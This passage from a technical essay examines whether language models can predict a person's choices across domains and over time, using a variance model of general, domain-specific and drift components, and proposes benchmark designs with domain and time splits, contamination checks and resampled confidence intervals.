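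The quantum experiment doesn't show whether a person's taste transfers to another field, because all its comparisons come from one field. Fan and colleagues also ran cross-domain experiments with real and simulated researchers. For evidence of transfer, weights and rules learned from a person's comparisons in one field would have to predict that person's choices in another, with no new comparisons to adjust them. Refitting the system in the second field would show only that the method works there too.

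Learning from judgments also requires the researcher's cooperation. Fifteen comparisons may take an afternoon, but the *TIGER* researchers each rated 2,000 ideas. Anyone can download a researcher's papers, so most simulated experts will probably continue to rely on them.

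## When near and recent history should win

Even a perfect method can carry over only what stays the same about a person from one domain to the next. A simple statistical model formalizes this limit and shows that in-domain history should usually give better predictions than history from other domains, even for an ideal predictor. A transfer gap alone therefore isn't evidence that a language model has modeled someone poorly.

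### A general part and a domain-specific part

Take one tendency, such as how heavily a researcher relies on synthetic training data, and measure it as the difference from the average researcher on the same topic. In domain d, the tendency is

t_d = g + s_d

The general part g is the same in every domain and varies between people with variance P. The domain-specific part s_d has variance Q and is independent across domains. A single record, such as one paper, shows the tendency plus noise with variance E, because coauthors, deadlines and the problem itself also affect its content.

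The share of the tendency's variance that the best linear prediction explains is the squared covariance between the evidence and the tendency, divided by the product of their variances. Averaging m in-domain records shrinks only the noise, so the average has variance P + Q + E/m. Its covariance with the tendency is P + Q, which gives

share from m in-domain records = (P + Q)² / ((P + Q)(P + Q + E/m)) = (P + Q) / (P + Q + E/m)

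With unlimited records from K distant domains the noise disappears, but the average still contains K domain-specific parts, so its variance is P + Q/K. Only the general part connects it to the new domain, so the covariance is P:

share from K distant domains = P² / ((P + Q/K)(P + Q))

Adding records from the same distant domain therefore helps only up to a point. It helps more to add records from more domains, because the parts specific to each domain cancel out, but the share can never exceed P/(P + Q).

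The table sets P + Q and E to 1, so that a single record is half signal and half noise.

| History | P = 0.3, Q = 0.7 | P = 0.8, Q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One in-domain record | 50% | 50% |
| Two in-domain records | 67% | 67% |
| Two records from one distant domain | 6% | 43% |
| Unlimited records from one distant domain | 9% | 64% |
| Unlimited records from unlimited distant domains | 30% | 80% |

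One in-domain record predicts better than any amount of distant history when the tendency is mostly domain-specific. As the tendency becomes more general, distant history becomes the better predictor, which with these variances happens above P = 0.71 for a single well-documented distant domain and above P = 0.5 for unlimited domains.

With equal numbers of records, distant history never predicts better than in-domain history, whatever the values of P and Q, and the two predict equally well only if Q is zero. This applies to the researcher benchmark, where both conditions used two papers. Gu and colleagues in effect assumed a large P, because they drew on psychological theories in which cognitive style is stable across situations, such as Kirton's distinction between people who adapt existing approaches and people who replace them. But even with P at 0.8, a perfect predictor would explain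 67% with two in-domain papers and 43% with two distant ones.

### Adding drift

People also change within a domain. Suppose that a tendency's correlation with its own value a year earlier is 0.8. After t years the correlation is 0.8^t, and the share that old records explain shrinks by the square of that:

share from records t years old = 0.8^(2t) × share from current records

One in-domain record explains 50% when it is current, 32% after a year and 8.4% after four years. In the first setting, the four-year figure is slightly below the 9% explained by extensive, current records from a distant domain. An assistant with plenty of shopping data from last month and a single four-year-old restaurant review might therefore predict someone's taste in food about as well from the shopping data as from the review.

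The distant papers in the researcher benchmark are typically about two years older. Drift at this rate would reduce the share that comes from two distant papers from 6% to 2.5% in the first setting, and from 43% to 17% in the second. Much of a transfer gap could therefore come from the papers' age, even when the general part is large.

The rate of 0.8 is only an illustration, but real rates may be close to it. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking* reports that a general measure of risk preference correlated 0.85 with itself after six months in 109 people. If all of the change were drift, the correlation after a year would be about 0.72. Some of the change must be measurement error, so the true drift is slower.

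Writing style also changes over time. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (*When Writing Style Drifts*, 2026) tested whether models could tell if two German texts from a fan fiction site had the same author. For reviews written less than a year apart, the F1 score was 0.90. For reviews nine to ten years apart, it was 0.69, barely above the 0.67 from always answering "same author" when half the pairs match. Scores for stories and forum posts started lower and fell by only about 0.08.

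*Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in English. Writers on Reddit and on mailing lists became much harder to recognise within 24 months, but they did not become less consistent. A model fitted to a later period recognised other texts from that period about as well as an earlier model had recognised texts from its own. The writers had moved to a new style that was just as distinctive, which is the kind of change the drift term describes.

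Over shorter periods, a person's usual level can be very stable, and a model can learn it from past records much better than it can learn when the person will depart from it. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied 238 people who recorded video diaries for up to 90 days and rated their symptoms of post-traumatic stress. A model trained on people's earlier days estimated their symptoms on each later day from that day's diary. Its average estimate for each person correlated 0.96 with that person's real average, but its estimates of day-to-day changes correlated only 0.30 with the real changes. For people the model hadn't trained on, the correlation for averages was 0.45.

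### Why some ignoring is correct

The best linear prediction doesn't take a record at face value. It starts from the average person and moves part of the way towards the record:

prediction = average + b × (record − average)

The weight b is the covariance between the record and the tendency, divided by the variance of the record. For one in-domain record, it is (P + Q)/(P + Q + E), or 0.5 with the values above. For one distant record, it is P/(P + Q + E), or 0.15 in the first setting. With that weight, if our researcher's inference paper was 2 points above average in its reliance on synthetic data, the best guess for the teaching paper would be 0.3 points above average.

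Ignoring the history means setting b to 0, and copying it means setting b to 1. The next table shows the average squared error of each approach with two records, where ignoring the history has an error of 1.

| History | Ignore | Copy | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in-domain records | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Two distant records, P = 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| Two distant records, P = 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

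Copying a person's past records halves the error when those records come from the same domain as the new topic. When the records come from a distant domain and little about the person carries over between topics, copying nearly doubles the error. In that case, even giving the history the best possible weight improves on ignoring it by only 6%, so a model that ignored it would lose little.

This matches the similarity scores in the researcher benchmark, which rose above the no-history level with in-domain papers and fell slightly below it with distant ones. A model that copies from both kinds of history in the same way would produce this pattern. Copying from a distant domain is the best policy only when both Q and E are zero. It treats every habit in the old papers as a general trait of the person, and human raters saw simple imitation in more than half of the proposals based on distant papers.

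Discounting works differently for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use adversarial fine-tuning. Suppose that 2% of papers on teaching with language models use it, and that this researcher's record raises the chance to 10%. The method is then five times as likely, but a single best-guess proposal should still leave it out. A model that had learned exactly the right amount from *ConjNLI* could therefore write a proposal that looks as if it had ignored the paper. Asking the model for probabilities, or for several proposals, would show whether it had taken the paper into account.

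A language model also needs evidence of which habits carry over from one domain to another. Two papers from a single domain can't provide it, so it has to come from many people's work in many domains, or from the same person's work in several.

### Measured shares for other traits

Psychologists have measured close counterparts of P and Q since the 1960s. They put the same people in several situations and divide the variation in their responses into three parts. The first is how much people's average responses across the situations differ, which corresponds to P. The second is how much each person's pattern across situations departs from the usual one, which corresponds to Q. The third is the average effect of each situation on everybody, which a model can predict without any personal history.

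*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) reviews these studies. The general share in the table is P/(P + Q), calculated from the reported figures. Unlimited distant situations could explain at most this share, and one distant situation could explain at most the square of that share.

| What the studies measured | P | Q | General share | Most from one distant situation |
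|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety in situations such as giving a speech or starting a long drive | 8% | 17% | 32% | 10% |
| Five broad personality traits | about 12% | about 12% | 50% | 25% |
| How supportive people find particular friends, relatives or mentors | 27% | 62% | 30% | 9% |
| Objective score in a video game with different teammates | 63% | 35% | 64% | 41% |

Anxiety and perceived support are very close to the model's first setting. Knowing exactly how anxious someone gets before a speech would explain at most about a tenth of the variation in how anxious they get, relative to others, before a long drive. Skill at a game is much more general, though the situations there differed only in the teammate. Studies that score each person once per situation can't separate Q from noise, so some of the general shares may be too low.

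Noise can hide a general trait, as it does with risk-taking. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* draws on 39 measures of it, from questionnaires to gambling tasks. One general factor accounted for 61% of the explained variance, and seven narrower factors, such as health, finance and traffic, accounted for the rest. But *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports only weak correlations between single measures, averaging 0.08 to 0.20 within a type of measure and 0.03 to 0.13 between types.

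In the variance model, the correlation between single records from different domains is P/(P + Q + E). If P is 0.61, Q is 0.39 and the correlation is 0.1, E must be about 5. One in-domain record would then explain only 16% of the tendency, and about five records from one distant domain would predict it better. A long history from elsewhere can therefore be more useful than a short one from the right domain if individual records are noisy and the trait is fairly general.

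A strong general factor also doesn't guarantee good predictions of specific behaviour. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* compared a general scale with separate questions about how attracted people were to risks in recreation, health, careers, finance, safety and social life. As the title indicates, the general scale fell short in predicting how often people took risks.

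### Writing style in new communities and genres

Writing style seems to carry over better than many of these traits. Yadav and colleagues studied 2,669 Reddit users who were active in at least ten communities. They fitted a model of each user's style to posts from some communities and tested it on posts from others. The true author was among the top eight candidates 68% of the time, compared with 75% when the training and test posts came from the same mix of communities.

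The variance model would partly predict the small drop because the history is broad. Each user's training posts came from at least six communities, so habits specific to any one of them could largely cancel out. Recognising an author is also easier than predicting what they will do, because a system can combine hundreds of weak clues, some of which may still reflect topic.

Even style varies a lot by domain. Yadav and colleagues found that, among the 40,000 authors in the full collection, a single style best described only 21%, while most had between two and four. The Wikipedia editors who were easiest to recognise in articles were the hardest to recognise on discussion pages.

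Kiefer and colleagues measured individual features of style, such as patterns in grammar and word choice, and gave each feature a stability score:

stability = 1 − (variation within an author across genres) / (variation between authors)

The average was 0.22, so a typical feature varied 78% as much between one author's genres as it did between authors. The score depended strongly on the pair of genres. It averaged 0.31 between reviews and forum posts but −0.06 between reviews and stories, where an author's own texts differed slightly more than texts by different authors did. These results show that some distant domains are more distant than others, but the variance model treats them all as equally distant. For a particular pair of domains, it is better to replace P/(P + Q) with the correlation between people's tendencies in the two. One well-documented distant domain then explains a share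 of the variance equal to the square of that correlation.

### Researchers who change field

None of this measures P and Q for the way researchers approach problems. The nearest large-scale evidence concerns how widely they roam. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, studied 3 million scientists and found that the number of fields F in which someone has published grows with their number of papers N roughly as

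F ∝ N^β

The exponent β varies considerably between people. It was 0.72 for Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics and computer science, and 0.23 for the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi. Doubling the number of papers therefore multiplied the number of fields by about 1.65 for Simon and 1.17 for Abbiendi. Scientists also tended to have a β similar to that of their doctoral or other primary advisors.

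Lin and colleagues interpret β as a persistent research style, which would make it part of the general component. Their evidence is indirect because they fitted one exponent to each whole career. Predicting the second half of a career from the first would be a stronger test. Even if a researcher's readiness to change fields does persist, it is little help in predicting what they will do in a new field.

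In the same study, the work that scientists cited most was less likely to be an early-career reference, and more likely to be a recent one, if they had moved widely. This result is less encouraging for simulation, because the people for whom we most need transfer may be those whose old papers are the poorest guide to their current thinking. Their way of reasoning could still be stable, though, since a new field requires new references anyway.

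Some methods do carry over to new topics. *Evolution of Research Method Usage Across the Academic Careers* (2026) describes scholars of library and information science adapting familiar methods to a wider range of topics. Content analysis, questionnaires and theoretical analysis appeared across many subjects, while bibliometric methods, which analyse publication and citation counts, were concentrated in the study of science itself. The study compares groups of scholars at different career stages, so it can't show how often one person reuses a method on a new topic. But it suggests that a good simulation should reuse general-purpose methods more readily than specialised ones. For our researcher, synthetic training data would be more likely to carry over than predicate-aware embeddings.

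### The three cases in the model

Kitchen ratings come closest to the favourable setting. Hundreds of reviews per customer average out most of the noise. If customers' standards carry over from electronics, as Zhang and colleagues think, those standards would act like a large general part.

Research topics are closer to the unfavourable case, because the two records are noisy and older and the methods to predict are specific. But P may well differ between aspects of the same researcher. Taboo scores rose with distant papers, which would fit a higher P for dislikes than for techniques.

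Surveys provide the only direct estimates of P and Q. If P is the general tendency to answer high or low that Ahn and colleagues measured in Twin-2K-500, and Q is people's stable reactions to particular questions, then distant questions could explain at most 6.4% of the variation in answers. But the regression on people's earlier answers explained 15.4%, so one general trait is evidently too few. Party loyalty carries over to questions about policy, and attitudes to spending carry over to shopping, but neither raises or lowers a person's answers to everything. A fuller model would have many traits, each relevant to only some domains.

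### Topic knowledge and skill

Because the model describes how people differ on the same topic, it leaves out the topic signal. That signal makes a measured transfer gap wider than P, Q, E and drift predict.

Topic and person are hard to separate because a topic can nearly identify a researcher. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 received five topic keywords from each of 34 recent papers on language processing and named two people who work on the problem. One of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. The figure was 53% when the model received the title and abstract, and 76% when it received the full text and was asked who wrote it. Style may explain some of the last increase, but a full paper also contains far more detail about its subject than an abstract does.

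The model also assumes a predictor that gives every record the right weight, so extra history may not help but never hurts on average. A low P therefore limits how much distant history can help, but it can't explain why distant papers lowered similarity in the researcher benchmark or why extra categories of reviews made GPT-5's kitchen predictions worse. Those losses must come from how the language models used the history or how the benchmark scored them.

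## How to split data by domain and time

To separate the effect of the person from the effect of the topic, a test has to vary three things about the history independently: whether it comes from the same person or someone else, whether its domain is near the target's or far from it, and whether it is recent or old. This gives eight kinds of history, and a run with no history is a ninth condition. The model should predict the same target in all nine, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from one target being harder than another.

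The table gives invented scores on the 1-to-5 similarity scale. The run with no history scores 3.4.

| Whose history | Near, recent | Distant, recent | Near, old | Distant, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| A matched person's | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

With recent history, the transfer gap is 3.7 − 3.3 = 0.4. The person signal is 0.1 in both domains, so the whole gap comes from topic.

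In this example, the person signal falls to zero in both domains as the records age, but changing the domain makes no difference to it. The model also scores below 3.4 with distant history, regardless of who wrote that history, so it would do better without it.

A benchmark that compares only near, recent history with distant, old history would measure a gap of 0.5. The share due to domain depends on which factor changes first. Changing domain first adds 0.4 to the gap and then age adds 0.1, while changing age first adds 0.2 and then domain adds 0.3. Averaging the two orders attributes 0.35 to domain and 0.15 to age, but researchers can calculate this only if they have tested the conditions in the two middle columns.

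The age of a person's records needs its own factor because its importance varies by task. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that uses people's earlier film tags to predict their later ones. It was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the base model. Removing its preference for recent records lowered accuracy to 71.4%, a loss of about a quarter of the gain over the base model. The same change had a smaller effect when the task was titling academic papers.

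### What user splits and time splits leave out

Standard splits in this field divide data by person or time, but not by domain. LaMP has had a user split and a time split since 2023. According to *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024), the time split lets researchers study the effect of recency.

*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended both splits to longer texts, such as abstracts, reviews and emails. In the temporal setting, a person's latest text goes into the test set, the second latest into the validation set and the third latest into the training set. Everything earlier becomes the history. The Reddit posts in one of the four tasks had no dates, so Kumar and colleagues assigned them at random. Later users of the data can easily miss this. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) uses that task from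 the "temporal" release along with two properly dated tasks.

Both kinds of split are still in use, for example in *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026). *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) made the user split harder by testing on the people least similar to the training population, but each test person's history and target can still be about the same subject.

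A person's latest text is a poor test of transfer if they wrote about the same topic a week earlier. Adding a domain split to Amazon or Reddit data could be easy, because Amazon sorts products into categories and Reddit sorts posts into communities. Researchers could keep the latest text as the target and remove every record in the same category or community from the person's history.

The choice of split can determine whether a method appears to work. Ganesan and colleagues showed this with 1,429 entries by 20 people from their video diary study. They trained the same model under three splits to estimate how severe a person's symptoms were on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the training average.

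| Test entries | Model's average error | Error of the training average |
|---|---|---|
| Random entries | 0.520 | 0.660 |
| New people | 0.757 | 0.619 |
| Later days from the same people | 0.455 | 0.598 |

The model beat the average on random entries and on later days but did worse than the average on new people. A random split puts entries by the same person in both training and test data, so the model can learn who tends to score high. It can also train on entries from after the test days.

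The reversal rests on a small sample. At the study's usual number of entries per person, the 421 test entries for new people would come from about six people. With all 238 participants and a different set of models, Ganesan and colleagues found that language-based models beat the average in every split, but the best version still depended on the split. Compressing each entry to between 64 and 128 numbers worked best for new people, while about 512 worked better for later days. Testing on the wrong split could therefore lead someone to choose a version that works less well for their purpose.

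Random splits cause the same trouble with domains, as in the German household survey.

### Deciding what counts as a domain

Annotators can sort records by hand, as they did for the 100 researchers in the March benchmark, but this is slow. Fixed rules are easier to apply and inspect. In their benchmark on forecasting research ideas, Li and colleagues assigned papers to 52 machine-learning topics using the same lists of names, aliases and keywords for every method and date.

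Those topics overlap, so a paper on retrieval for medical images could belong to two of them. This overlap is fine for forecasting what a community will publish, but in a domain split the paper could count as both near and distant. The simplest fix is to count a record as distant only if it shares no topic with the target.

A third option is to cluster texts whose vectors lie close together, but raw similarity can be misleading. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) used SPECTER2 to compare AI-generated research ideas with later papers and found that similarities between AI texts were concentrated between 0.91 and 0.98. With a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea matched some later paper. At 0.96, 81% of one system's ideas matched, compared with 42% of another's.

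On that scale, two AI papers with a similarity of 0.92 are about as different as AI papers get. Reporting distance as a rank is therefore better, such as the share of random paper pairs that are closer together than the record and the target. Researchers can then plot scores against distance instead of using a single boundary between near and distant.

Clustering papers by their whole abstracts can also hide a change of domain. If a researcher takes a favourite method into a new field, the method's vocabulary may group the new paper with the old ones, and the split would then discard some of the clearest cases of transfer. Sorting papers only by the problem they address avoids this. For our researcher, that means using only the background passages of *ConjNLI* and the teaching paper.

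The March benchmark showed that automatic sorting still needs a human check. Reviewers should check the sorting before anyone runs the models, so that the scores can't influence where the boundaries go.

### Making the histories comparable

Near-duplicates are more common in near history, where they can reveal the answer and widen the transfer gap. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu and colleagues removed the target itself, records with the same source identifier, exact copies and texts with almost identical vectors. Studies that use research papers should also remove workshop versions, theses and follow-ups that summarise the target.

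Coauthors create a similar imbalance. Our researcher's other papers on teaching probably share more authors with the target than *ConjNLI* does, so they may reveal the team's habits as well as the researcher's. One fix is to drop every record that shares any author besides the researcher with the target. If that leaves too few papers, the near and distant histories can at least contain equal numbers of records with shared coauthors. The matched histories should exclude the researcher's collaborators, as they did in *MUSES*.

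It is easy to overlook that a dataset may combine people with the same name into one author. In a transfer test, their merged records would look like one researcher changing topic. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* selects the 101 authors with the longest histories from the LongLaMP abstracts. They average 1,291 records each, compared with about 118 in the original benchmark. Few researchers write over a thousand papers, so some of these authors may be several people. Ajith and colleagues reduced this risk in *PreScience* by separating authors with similar names before building the benchmark.

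Each kind of history should have the same number of records and be about the same length. The retriever should also select records from pools of the same size, since the best two of 40 papers will usually be more relevant than the best two of three. Methods that vary the length of the history need a common limit. For example, the method in *Less Is Personal* used an average of 302 tokens for people with short histories and 727 for those with long ones.

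Finding matched records is the hardest part, and researchers should report how well the matching worked. Liu and colleagues found three acceptable substitutes for 87.5% of the records and excluded the rest from the comparison. The excluded records may well have been the most distinctive, in which case the reported person signal is too low. On the characteristics used for matching, the records differed from their substitutes by an average of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 from random users' records.

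Another of their controls keeps the person's own records but shuffles the responses among them, so that a film description might appear with the tag the person gave a different film. Compared with no history, the shuffled records raised the log-probability of the real answer by 0.018 per token, while the intact records raised it by 0.041. More than half of the benefit therefore depended on how the person had responded to each item, though some of the loss may have occurred because shuffled records are also bad examples of the task. A version of this control for researchers could pair the background of *ConjNLI* with the approach from the grading paper.

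### Old records from the right domain

The column for near, old history is often empty, because people who have just moved to a topic have only recent work on it. Work by people who return to a topic can fill it. Suppose our researcher had written about conjunctions in 2019 and teaching in 2023, then returned to conjunctions in 2025. With the 2025 paper as the target, the 2019 paper is near and old and the 2023 paper is distant and recent, so one person would supply both combinations that an ordinary change of topic lacks.

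To fill all four columns, a person must have been active in both domains in both periods. This is common among shoppers, who keep buying both books and kitchen goods. It is rarer among researchers, but the finding that scientists often switch between topic groups suggests that a large database would contain some who qualify.

People who return to an old topic may not be typical. They might have unusually stable interests, or they might return because their old approach still works there. Researchers can check this by comparing how well the model does with recent history on a similar topic and with old history on a distant one, since people who don't return have both kinds too. If the gap in performance is similar in both groups, the results are more likely to apply generally.

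Age may not matter equally in both domains, so filling an empty column by assuming that it does can give the wrong score. In the invented example, age lowers the score by 0.1 with the person's own distant history. Assuming the same drop predicts a score of 3.6 for near, old history, but the actual score is 3.5. That error of 0.1 is as large as the person signal the study is meant to measure.

### Dating each record

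If a split gives each cluster of papers a single date, the history can include papers written after the target. Suppose one cluster has papers from 2019, 2023 and 2024, and another has papers from 2021, 2022 and 2022. The first has the later average date, so a rule like the one in the 217-researcher benchmark would use it for the test. A model could then have to predict the 2019 paper from work done two or three years later. Dating each record separately and allowing only records from before the target prevents this.

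The cutoff date has to apply to the content too. Li and colleagues sorted papers by the date of first submission so that later revisions couldn't move a paper into the test period, but they point out that this doesn't guarantee that the stored text is the version available at the time. Ajith and colleagues also matched supporting data to the paper's date, so that an author's citation count, for example, is the count on the day the paper appeared. Live searches are riskier. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that unreliable metadata lets later material through date filters.

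Written profiles also need dates. If a language model summarises a researcher's whole career, the summary may describe their work on teaching even when the test withholds their papers on that topic. Writing a new profile for each target from only the permitted records avoids this.

A single cutoff date makes the results depend on what was popular that year. Li and colleagues instead used 12 monthly cutoffs, from July 2024 to June 2025, for each of their 52 topics, which gave 624 tests. For the 1 July 2024 cutoff, a model could use papers from April 2024 up to that day, and the targets were papers from 2 July to 31 October.

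The history grows with each step in this design, so later tests differ from earlier ones in both date and amount of material. The number of earlier papers ranged from 33 to 4,530 across the tests. A fixed window, such as the previous two years, would avoid most of this variation. The target periods also overlap, so the 12 tests on a topic are not independent.

For people who change topic, rolling cutoffs could also show how many papers in the new domain a model needs before it predicts the person well. The first test would come just before the person's first paper in the new domain, when all their history is distant. Later tests would add papers from the new domain to the history one at a time. Matched histories would have to grow in the same way, to show how much of the improvement comes from learning about the topic.

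### Contamination

Splitting data by date can't stop a model from recalling a paper in its training data, so the safest targets are papers that appeared after the training cutoff of every model that writes a profile or a simulation. The judge can have a later cutoff, since it is given the real answer.

The test period has to start after the model's knowledge cutoff. Jiang's simulated forecasts start from June 2023 but use a model with knowledge up to December 2023, so the model may have been trained on papers from the first six months of the test period. This overlap creates a risk of leakage, although the paper describes it as a safety margin against leakage.

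Published training cutoffs are approximate. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (*Reading or Remembering?*, 2026) searched the open training data of OLMo-2 for documents from the US central bank and found none dated after 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. Some developers publish no cutoff, which is why *LibEvoBench* (2026) left the Qwen3.5 models out of one analysis.

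The same analysis shows that models' knowledge declines before the cutoff as well as after it. On parts of software libraries that change between versions, scores fell by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. This is probably because less code used the newest releases when developers collected the training data.

This gradual decline undermines the usual check for contamination, which compares scores on targets before and after the cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (August 2026), Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on forecasting questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised the answers, but four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can't separate memorised answers from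 legitimate knowledge of recent events.

They offer two ways to measure the leakage. One looks for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade smoothly. The other uses a second model that is too old to have seen any of the answers:

leakage = (drop in the tested model's score after the cutoff) − (drop in the older model's score on the same targets)

Suppose a new model scores 3.6 on targets from before its cutoff and 3.3 on later ones, while an older model scores 3.2 and 3.1 on the same two sets. The new model drops by 0.3 and the older one by 0.1, so the estimated leakage is 0.2. This assumes both models would have dropped equally without leakage. If the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the estimate will be too high.

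*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports jumps of the first kind. On forecasting questions, GPT-5.1's squared error rose by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. Human forecasters found the questions from before and after the cutoffs about equally hard. Telling the models to ignore what they knew did not solve the problem. But Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs for five models that had looked suspicious under the usual check. The size of the problem evidently depends on the model and the questions, so each benchmark needs its own test.

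Even a vague memory of the right answer can substantially reduce a model's error. If the memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards that answer, the squared error falls by a share of 1 − (1 − w)², so moving halfway removes 75% of it.

Simpler checks for contamination give only weak reassurance. *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked five models about ten target papers each, and none recognised any of them, but a model can learn a paper's idea without remembering its title. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's forecasts for earlier and later periods and found a difference of 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The periods also differed in the amount of literature, so the result neither shows contamination nor rules it out.

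Stable scores can also result from output that is too broad to test for memorisation. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) ran the same systems at cutoffs on both sides of GPT-4.1's training boundary. Later research took up 92% to 98% of one system's questions at every cutoff, but the questions were so broad that memorised details would hardly have helped.

A recognition test also needs a baseline of models that could not have seen the answers, because even they can score above chance. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2% in that quarter. Some models trained only on earlier text scored as high as 0.64 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, probably because they associated certain dates and periods with growth. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared newer models with these older ones and found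 that most of the newer ones did remember which years had been strong.

In persona tests, even if the target is new, the training data may also contain the near papers that the distant condition is supposed to withhold. A model that recognises our researcher from *ConjNLI* could recall earlier work on teaching, which would make the transfer gap look smaller than it is. Removing the name only partly solves this, since models can often identify an author from the text alone. The cleanest test would use people who moved to a new domain after the model's cutoff, so that the training data contains neither the target nor the near papers.

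Such a test soon goes out of date. The *PreScience* test papers run from October 2024 to October 2025. They were new to GPT-5.1, but models trained in 2026 have probably read many of them. Li and colleagues recommend recording forecasts before the target papers appear and scoring them later. This takes time, but the models can't have memorised the answers.

### Scores within and between people

When each person has several targets, a single overall score can hide an important difference between the model's between-person and within-person scores. The between-person score compares each person's average prediction with their real average, and the within-person score measures how well the model predicts variation among one person's targets. Ganesan and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.655 on later days, although the model predicted people's averages very well and the variation within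 each person poorly. When both the people and the days were new, the correlations were 0.468 between people and 0.214 within them.

A copying model can predict differences between people well but differences within one person's work badly. Suppose our researcher uses synthetic data in most papers but not in the teaching work. A model that predicts synthetic data everywhere would correctly rank the researcher as a frequent user but miss the exception. Evaluators should subtract the average for each topic before calculating within-person scores. Otherwise, a model can score well just by predicting that teaching papers generally use less synthetic data, without capturing anything specific to this person.

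### A human ceiling and blind ratings

A researcher can't write the same paper twice, the way a survey participant can answer the same question twice, without remembering the first. Ajith and colleagues used a paraphrase of the real abstract as an upper reference, and it scored much higher than GPT-5's attempts. This shows that the judge can recognise a good match, but it doesn't show how predictable the paper was.

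People who know the researcher's work would provide a better ceiling. Former coauthors who haven't seen the new paper could read its background passage and write the approach they expect. If their answers averaged 3.8 out of 5, a model that scored 3.7 would be doing very well.

Raters should not know which condition produced a text or how an automated judge rated it. In an early study by Li and colleagues, one expert reviewed disagreements with the judge after reading its explanations, and accepted 36 of the 40 matches it had found (90%). In a later study, eight annotators worked without seeing the judge's output, and the estimated share of correct matches was 46%. The samples and instructions also differed, so blinding can't explain the whole difference. The eight annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.135), perhaps because their instructions were brief.

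Asking raters narrower questions may help. Liu and colleagues asked them about accuracy and style separately, showed the texts in random order and hid which method had produced each one. The raters agreed moderately, with kappas between 0.41 and 0.47.

Raters also need separate questions about whether the model copies the history and whether it ignores it. To measure copying, raters could read a proposal alongside two histories, the one the model received and a matched one it didn't, without knowing which is which. They would mark every specific method the proposal shares with either history. Overlap with the unseen history shows how much occurs by coincidence, and any additional overlap with the history the model received estimates copying. Rating the researchers' real passages in the same way would show how often people reuse their own methods.

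To measure how much a model ignores a person's history, raters could read two proposals for the same target, one based on that history and one on a matched person's, and guess which history led to which. If they are right only half the time, the history had no effect they could detect.

### Intervals that resample people

Several papers by one researcher provide less information than the same number of papers by different researchers. If each of n people has m targets, and the scores of one person's targets have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent targets is

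n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 people, eight targets each and a correlation of 0.3 between targets from the same person, the 800 targets provide about as much information as 258 independent ones. A confidence interval that treats all 800 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.8.

A bootstrap that resamples people accounts for this. It draws people at random from the sample, with replacement, keeps all of each person's targets and conditions together, and recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) used 100,000 draws of whole people to compare two kinds of memory for survey simulations. Liu and colleagues also resampled users, and Li and colleagues resampled whole topics. If one matched person is the control for several others,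 those comparisons are also linked and should stay together in the resampling.

With nine conditions and several models, some differences will look significant by chance. Arunkumar and colleagues compared seven newer models with a small model whose training covered the same period. Four of the seven differences were significant on their own, but none were after correcting for multiple comparisons. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as the loss of person signal between near and distant domains.

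That comparison needs many researchers because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose the person signal varies independently in each domain, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between researchers. The loss of person signal then has a standard deviation of about 0.7. With 100 researchers, the 95% interval for the mean loss would be ±0.14, so even an estimated loss of zero would be compatible with losing the entire person signal of 0.1. Using all 217 researchers would reduce the margin to about 0.09, and reducing it to 0.05 would take roughly 770.
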